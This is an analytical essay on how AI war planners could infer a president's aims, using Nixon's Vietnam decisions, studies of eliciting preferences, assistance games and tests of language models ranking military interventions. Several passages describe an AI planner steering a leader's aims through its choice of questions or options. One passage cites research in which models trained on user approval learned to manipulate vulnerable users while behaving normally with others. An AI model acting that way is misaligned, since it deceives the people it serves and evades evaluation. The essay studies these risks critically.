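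This dispute is partly about two different things, the terms Nixon would accept and the outcome he preferred. The tape is good evidence of the first, since he and Kissinger were discussing what they could accept, but weaker evidence of the second. A president could hope that South Vietnam would survive and still sign an agreement that he expected to last two years. An AI planner that learned "two years" as his aim would have no reason to recommend helping Saigon after that. If it learned only his promises to Thieu, it would advise rejecting the agreement he signed.

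Nixon's behaviour after January 1973 does not clearly show whether he meant to enforce the agreement. North Vietnam soon sent more men and supplies south, and he did not resume bombing the North, which supports Kimball and Hughes. But he was waiting until late March for the last American prisoners to come home, Watergate was weakening him by April, and Congress ended all American bombing in Indochina from 15 August. A record of Nixon rejecting a strike while he was still politically free to order it, and giving his reasons, would be stronger evidence than the absence of strikes.

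### The bombing of 1972

The bombing of 1972 looks like a case where a leader's behaviour changed after a constraint was lifted. Johnson had refused to mine North Vietnam's harbours, partly for fear of China and the Soviet Union. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. On 8 May he announced that he was mining the harbours, and he began a much heavier bombing campaign. China and the Soviet Union protested but did not intervene, and Nixon's planned summit in Moscow went ahead two weeks later.

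Nixon ordered the mining and heavy bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, so the order cannot show what Johnson had wanted. Nixon's own earlier decision is a better test of whether the United States had wanted to do this all along and only the rival powers had stopped it. He had considered a similar plan in the autumn of 1969 but called it off. By 1972 relations with China had improved, and he went ahead.

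But any of several other changes could have led Nixon to bomb more heavily in 1972, even if his aims had stayed the same and the opening to China had never happened. At the end of March, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery. An army of that kind needs far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so attacks on its supplies would do more damage. Nixon also had few American ground troops left in Vietnam, so air power was almost his only means of preventing a defeat, and he faced an election in November.

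Nixon's peace terms reveal more about his aims than the bombing does. In his May 1972 speech announcing the mining of North Vietnam's ports, he offered to withdraw all American forces within four months of a ceasefire and the return of prisoners, and he did not demand that North Vietnam withdraw its army. He had reduced his demands even as he escalated the war. A planner that took the bombing as a sign of larger ambitions would have advised him to insist on a North Vietnamese withdrawal, which he had already stopped demanding.

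After winning re-election, Nixon bombed again around Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December. Voters and rival powers restrained him less by then, yet the agreement he signed in January differed little from the draft his negotiators had reached in October. If he had been holding out for terms that would let South Vietnam survive, this was his best chance to insist on them. His defenders can point out that a hostile Congress was about to return and might have cut off money for the war. The bombing shows that Nixon would use great force to get an agreement and reassure Thieu, but not how long he wanted the agreement to last.

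## Asking leaders what they want, and how the asking changes the answer

A historian can't ask Nixon how long he wanted the Paris agreement to last, but a planning system that works for a living president can put such questions to her. Her answers could clarify aims that her choices leave ambiguous. How much they help depends on whether she can say what she wants and how much the question itself affects her answer.

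### Objectives that people leave out

Even people with no reason to hide anything give incomplete answers. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 and matched the ticked items to what they had written. Any ticked item they could not match was an objective they had recognised only when they saw it.

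| Decision | Students | Objectives they named | Objectives they only recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Choosing a business school (full-time students)** | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| **Choosing a business school (weekend executive students)** | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| **Choosing a summer internship** | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues describe this as omitting nearly half, but in all three studies the average student missed slightly more than half.

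Students often left out objectives that mattered to them. In the first study, 71 per cent had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. They ranked the objectives straight after the matching exercise, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. In the second study the researchers therefore waited a week before asking for rankings, and 35 per cent of students had missed the objective they ranked first. The internship students were making their decision at the time and had a week to think about their lists. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had named at 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

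The students may have ticked extra items to look thorough. To check that they were paying attention, the researchers also had them rate an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. But the recognised objectives may not have mattered to them beforehand. A student might have started to care about meeting interesting people only after reading "allows me to meet interesting people". A master list would help a planner recover an aim that a president had forgotten, but if the president formed the aim while reading the list, whoever wrote it partly supplied that aim.

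Keeney had seen the same pattern among senior managers. In 1995 he began interviewing 12 executives of Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about what its new software company should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and society. The executives could correct the written record afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named just 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The executives later agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted.

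Agreement in a group is weaker evidence than each executive ticking the items alone, because people may not object to a colleague's objective even if they don't share it. Combining lists could also hide a conflict in a war cabinet. In 1965, Lodge's hope that the Viet Cong would fade away could have appeared on the same list as the Joint Chiefs' aim of defeating them, although the two called for different wars.

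Bond and colleagues warn that decision models built on what people report will often leave out things those people care about. Suppose a president lists territory, casualties and the unity of her alliance, but forgets refugees. Her AI planner would then score two plans as equal if they matched on those three, even if one drove half a million people across a border. The studies don't directly show that people with longer lists make better decisions, but an AI planner has less chance than a person of noticing an omission halfway through.

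### Getting a fuller list

The same researchers tested remedies in a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and then got another chance with one of six prompts.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average |
| --- | --- |
| **Review your list** | 0.55 |
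| **Warning that people usually miss over half** | 2.77 |
| **Warning, plus a request for at least three more** | 3.08 |
| **Warning, plus a request for at least six more** | 3.90 |
| **Warning, plus a request for at least nine more** | 4.87 |
| **Warning, plus four category headings** | 3.56 |

Asking students to review the list had almost no effect, because most thought they had finished. The warning had a large effect, and ambitious targets increased it further. The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones. The category headings did not reliably improve on the warning alone.

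Categories looked more useful in a smaller study, in which 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic and then added 4.5 more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But some of that gain may have come from having a second attempt. Other students who saw headings from the start wrote longer lists than students without headings (12.7 objectives against 9.2) but missed just as many items on the master list. Students who began with four sample objectives missed more items than those who began with a blank page (10.8 against 7.9). Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

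An AI war planner that began by suggesting example aims, such as territory or casualties, could therefore narrow the president's answer. It would do better to let her write her own list, warn her that it is probably incomplete, and only then show her other possibilities. Bond and colleagues recommend that members of a group try to double their own lists before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas draws them away from their own.

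Warning a leader that her list is incomplete can also lead her to add aims she doesn't hold. A president who is told that research has found lists like hers to omit half of the leader's aims, and that she should find nine more, may write down "regional prestige" just to satisfy the request. The planner would then try to maximise that too. Asking her a week later which items she would keep might catch some of these additions.

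Bond and colleagues also advise analysts to ask why each objective matters. Carenini and Poole (2002) explain the reason for such questions in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, a paper on how AI systems should learn preferences. They distinguish fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which only help to achieve something else. If someone had asked McNaughton why progress inside South Vietnam was his "main aim", he might have answered that it protected America's reputation, and a planner would then have known not to count the same aim twice.

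People may also name whatever is easy to judge. *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* (MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros, 2007) distinguishes product features that are important but hard to assess from features that are easy to assess and that people associate with the important ones. The body count in Vietnam was similarly easy to assess, and officials associated it with winning.

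### A building code for questions

A complete list of a leader's aims doesn't show how much each one matters to them, and people often decide that while answering. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because the interviewer helps to build a set of values instead of digging up an existing one. They propose a "building code", guidelines to guard against known faults in how those values are built.

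One common fault is avoiding trade-offs. Many presidents would rather say that soldiers and towns both matter enormously than say how many soldiers a town is worth. Carenini and Poole mention a traditional remedy called swing weights, which makes people consider the range of each outcome. An interviewer might ask the president to imagine the worst case, with no territory regained and 3,000 soldiers dead. If regaining all 40 lost villages is worth 100 points, how many points would she give to reducing the deaths from 3,000 to 2,500? If she says 30 and every death counts equally, reducing the deaths to zero should be worth six times as much, or 180 points. If she gives that 30 points too, she is probably responding to the word "deaths" and ignoring the number.

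The rules for interviewing a leader also depend on the purpose of the interview. To predict which plan the president will sign, the interviewer should reproduce the conditions of her decision, including the time pressure, the usual advisers and their usual wording. To help her decide well, the interviewer should remove as many of those influences as possible. A planner that confused the two purposes might present her habits under pressure as her considered values.

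For a planner, the code suggests three practical checks.

The planner could ask the president to choose between two settlements, and separately ask what change to one would make them equally good. If her answers conflict, as they did for most people in the road-safety study, averaging them would hide the conflict. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings. The planner can show the president both answers and ask her to resolve the conflict, but what she then says may be a new preference.

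To test whether a leader's preference is stable, a planner could offer her the same two ceasefire lines with and without a more extreme third, or describe the land she keeps in one briefing and the land she gives up in another. A preference that stays the same across these changes is a safer basis for planning. This works best in exercises, because an official who does it during a real decision is manipulating the leader's choice.

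If the planner asks the leader again in June and gets a different answer, her values may have drifted or the generals may have revised their estimates. To help tell these apart, the planner should record what she thinks the odds and costs are each time it asks. It should also expect her answers to look somewhat more stable than her aims, since a politician who remembers her last answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

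All this takes time. An AI could shorten the process by questioning many leaders thoroughly, grouping them by their answers, and then asking a new president just enough to find her group. Carenini and Poole think this may work well for prediction but cause trouble when the system gives advice. Even if the shortcut produced the same weights as a full interview, the president would miss the chance to work through the trade-offs herself, so she might not understand or accept advice based on them. They suggest that detailed explanations might make up for some of this.

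### Planning with two possible aims

A planner can consider several possible accounts of a leader's aims at once. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have. It updates these probabilities as the person acts or answers questions, and chooses whatever has the highest expected reward. Since it might be wrong about the person's aims, it often has a reason to ask before acting.

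Suppose a president's main aim is either to recover a whole province (aim 1) or to stop the fighting for good (aim 2). Plan A is to launch a large offensive, and plan B is to hold the line while diplomats negotiate.

| | Aim 1: recover the province | Aim 2: stop the fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plan A: offensive** | 10 | −20 |
| **Plan B: hold and negotiate** | 4 | 5 |

If p is the probability of aim 1, plan A is better when

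10p − 20(1 − p) > 4p + 5(1 − p),

which simplifies to 31p > 25, or p above about 0.81. A planner that put aim 1 at 70 per cent should therefore recommend plan B, even though aim 1 is more than twice as likely as aim 2. An offensive that the president didn't want would do too much harm.

Asking her would be better still. Without more information, plan B has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. If the planner could learn her aim for certain and pick the right plan, the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. A truthful answer is worth up to 4.2, so the planner should wait for one unless the delay would reduce the expected value by more than that.

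Real answers are less reliable. Suppose a president with aim 1 would say so 90 per cent of the time, while one with aim 2 would claim aim 1 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to sound resolute. If she names aim 1, its probability rises from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.91,

and the planner should recommend the offensive. But suppose the question was "Do you want the province back?", and 60 per cent of presidents who mainly wanted peace would also say yes. The same answer then raises the probability only to 0.78, and plan B is still better. The planner has to know how its own wording affects the answers, and one president will answer too few questions to teach it that.

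To set the scores, someone also has to judge how bad a mistake under one aim is compared with a mistake under the other. This can't be worked out from how the president ranks the plans under each aim. Tripling both scores under aim 2, to −60 and 15, would not change how a president with that aim ranks the plans or any gambles between them, but it would raise the threshold for the offensive from 0.81 to 0.93.

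### When the question settles the aim

The basic assistance game assumes that the president already has one of the two aims. If she is undecided, the figure of 70 per cent doesn't describe a hidden fact about her, and the question may help to make up her mind. Simon (2008) points to several theories in which people resolve a hard choice by reconstructing the task. A president torn between two aims may thus be unusually open to influence from how someone frames the problem.

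Suppose the planner can ask the leader only one question. If it asks "Do you want the province back?", there is a 90 per cent chance that she will settle on aim 1. If it asks "Do you want the killing to stop?", there is an 80 per cent chance that she will settle on aim 2. If the planner scores itself by how well it serves the aim she settles on, the first question has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, and the second has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

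The planner would ask about the province, because its plans can satisfy that aim more fully. This would steer the leader towards an offensive, even though nobody had programmed the planner to favour one. If the scores for aim 2 were tripled, the first question would be worth 10.5 and the second 14, so the planner would steer her towards peace instead. Which way it steered her would therefore depend on the scale of the scores, which her choices cannot determine.

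Micah Carroll and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's preferences can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. They show that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward the AI for changing them. They also compare eight ways of defining what the AI should pursue, and find that each either permits influence people would not want or makes the AI too cautious.

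An AI planner advising a president could judge plans by the values she held when the war began. But she may since have learned that people in an occupied town face reprisals, and rightly come to care more about freeing it. Using the values she ends up with would account for this change, but it would also reward the planner for persuading her to want whatever was easy to achieve. A third option is to use the values she would have reached without the planner. Nobody can observe those, and her human advisers would have influenced them too.

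Asking a leader what she wants can change her answer, which is a serious difficulty for assistance games but not a reason to prefer a planner that never asks. Such a planner would still have to present plans, and choosing among them could shape her aims just as much.

### Influence through the list of options

If an AI system shows a president four plans a month, she may never hear about the plans it leaves out. Suppose she has no preference between offensives and negotiation and picks at random. If three of the four plans are offensives, she will choose an offensive about 75 per cent of the time. A system that inferred her preferences by counting her choices would record a three-to-one preference for offensives, and it might offer her even more of them the next month.

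A better program would correct the counting error by allowing for how many plans of each kind it had offered. But approving offensives for several months may also change what she wants, making her care more about territory, much as the students in the job-offer study came to care more about whatever favoured the job they chose. The program would then record her aims accurately after helping to change them.

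Later work suggests that such influence can be hard to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else. If an army trained an AI planner on a president's approval of its plans, tests with staff officers might not show how the planner behaved with the president.

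The comparison is limited because simulated users can give feedback thousands of times, while a president makes few big decisions. A planner would have little chance to learn a president's particular weak points from her own choices, but it could learn weak points that people share from officials or from training on the public.

As simple precautions, one team could draft the options while another recorded the president's aims, and her staff could keep every list of options, including the plans they removed before she saw it. She could also write down her aims before she first used the system. Comparing that statement with the aims on record a year later would show how much her aims had changed, but not whether the system, the war or her own reflection had changed them.

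### What a language model assumes when nobody states the aims

Leaders often leave their aims vague on purpose, so a planner may have to work without clear answers. A language model asked to rank plans will still do so, and it has to weigh their outcomes without those answers.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, measured those weights in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Chupilkin told the model it led a nuclear-armed power and presented a plan for military intervention. The five scenarios included a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian air campaign and the defence of a partner. Seven facts varied within each scenario, each with two values, which made 128 versions per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The prompts did not describe how the leader weighed victory against deaths or public opinion.

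| Change in the scenario | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| **Domestic support of 65 per cent instead of 25** | +25.6 |
| **Chance of quick victory of at least 70 per cent instead of at most 30** | +22.9 |
| **Universal instead of limited condemnation abroad** | −8.9 |
| **At least 10,000 of its own troops killed instead of at most 1,000** | −7.6 |
| **Economic loss of at least 5 per cent of GDP instead of at most 2** | −6.5 |
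| **At least 10,000 civilians killed instead of at most 5,000** | −5.7 |
| **Opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year** | +1.1 |

The average score was 35, so the model's answers did not especially favor war. But public support counted most strongly as a reason to fight, and a president might not want a planner that gives it that much weight.

Chupilkin is concerned that civilian deaths mattered least of the four costs. That conclusion is less secure because the ranges differ, which is also why the building code recommends swing weights. The figures for civilians differ by at least 5,000 deaths and those for soldiers by at least 9,000. Between those cut-offs, the score falls by about 1.1 points per thousand civilian deaths and 0.8 per thousand soldier deaths, so a civilian death has the larger effect. However, the model may have responded mainly to whether a number sounded high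 or low, rather than to the number of deaths itself.

Chupilkin also ran one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four other models and found the main drivers remarkably consistent. But the results varied more than that suggests. The average score was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A high chance of victory made Sonnet 3.5 less willing to invade, by about 8 points. For GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.0, condemnation abroad mattered more than support at home. All five models are old by 2026 standards, so the particular weights they gave each factor are out of date. Still, the differences suggest that switching models could change a planner's view of a war even if the president's aims stayed the same.

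Before relying on a model, a military user could test how much stated aims affect its scores. Officials could run the same scenarios with no stated aims, then with a paragraph saying that the president cares most about civilian lives, and then with one saying that she cares most about speed. If the scores barely changed, the model would be relying on its own defaults. If small changes in wording changed the scores a lot, the president's staff would need to write that paragraph as carefully as they would write an order.

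### Software that models decision makers

The American military has tried to build software that reflects how particular kinds of people decide. In the Moment, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, concerns medical triage, in which medics must choose whom to treat first. Its researchers look for attributes that distinguish trusted medics who would make different choices in the same emergency, and try to build algorithms that match them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites the programme as an example of narrow decision support.

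In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of decision makers, such as concern for fairness or for what patients morally deserve. They steered language models towards different attributes by describing those attributes in the prompt. The models were applying values the researchers had already named, and they didn't have to work out what a medic was trying to achieve, because everyone doing triage wants to treat casualties.

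Some of this might carry over to war planning. A commander who is cautious about uncertain information in triage exercises could also be cautious about it when deciding on air strikes. But no number of triage decisions would show whether a president would accept a ceasefire that left half a province in enemy hands.

The CIA's virtual presidents and prime ministers come closer to modelling political aims, but they are built to predict leaders' behaviour. A good imitation of a foreign leader should exaggerate and evade questions where the real leader would. Outsiders can't check how well the agency's versions do this. Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny for any system that predicts human decisions, which are more complex than the weather and harder to observe.

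A virtual leader is also limited by what its makers know. A virtual Johnson built only from his speeches would have lacked the doubts he voiced on the telephone. If the CIA's method were used to model a US president, her staff could supply far better private records, and they might be tempted to consult the copy when she was busy. The copy would answer even questions she had never considered, and her staff would have no record to check those answers against.
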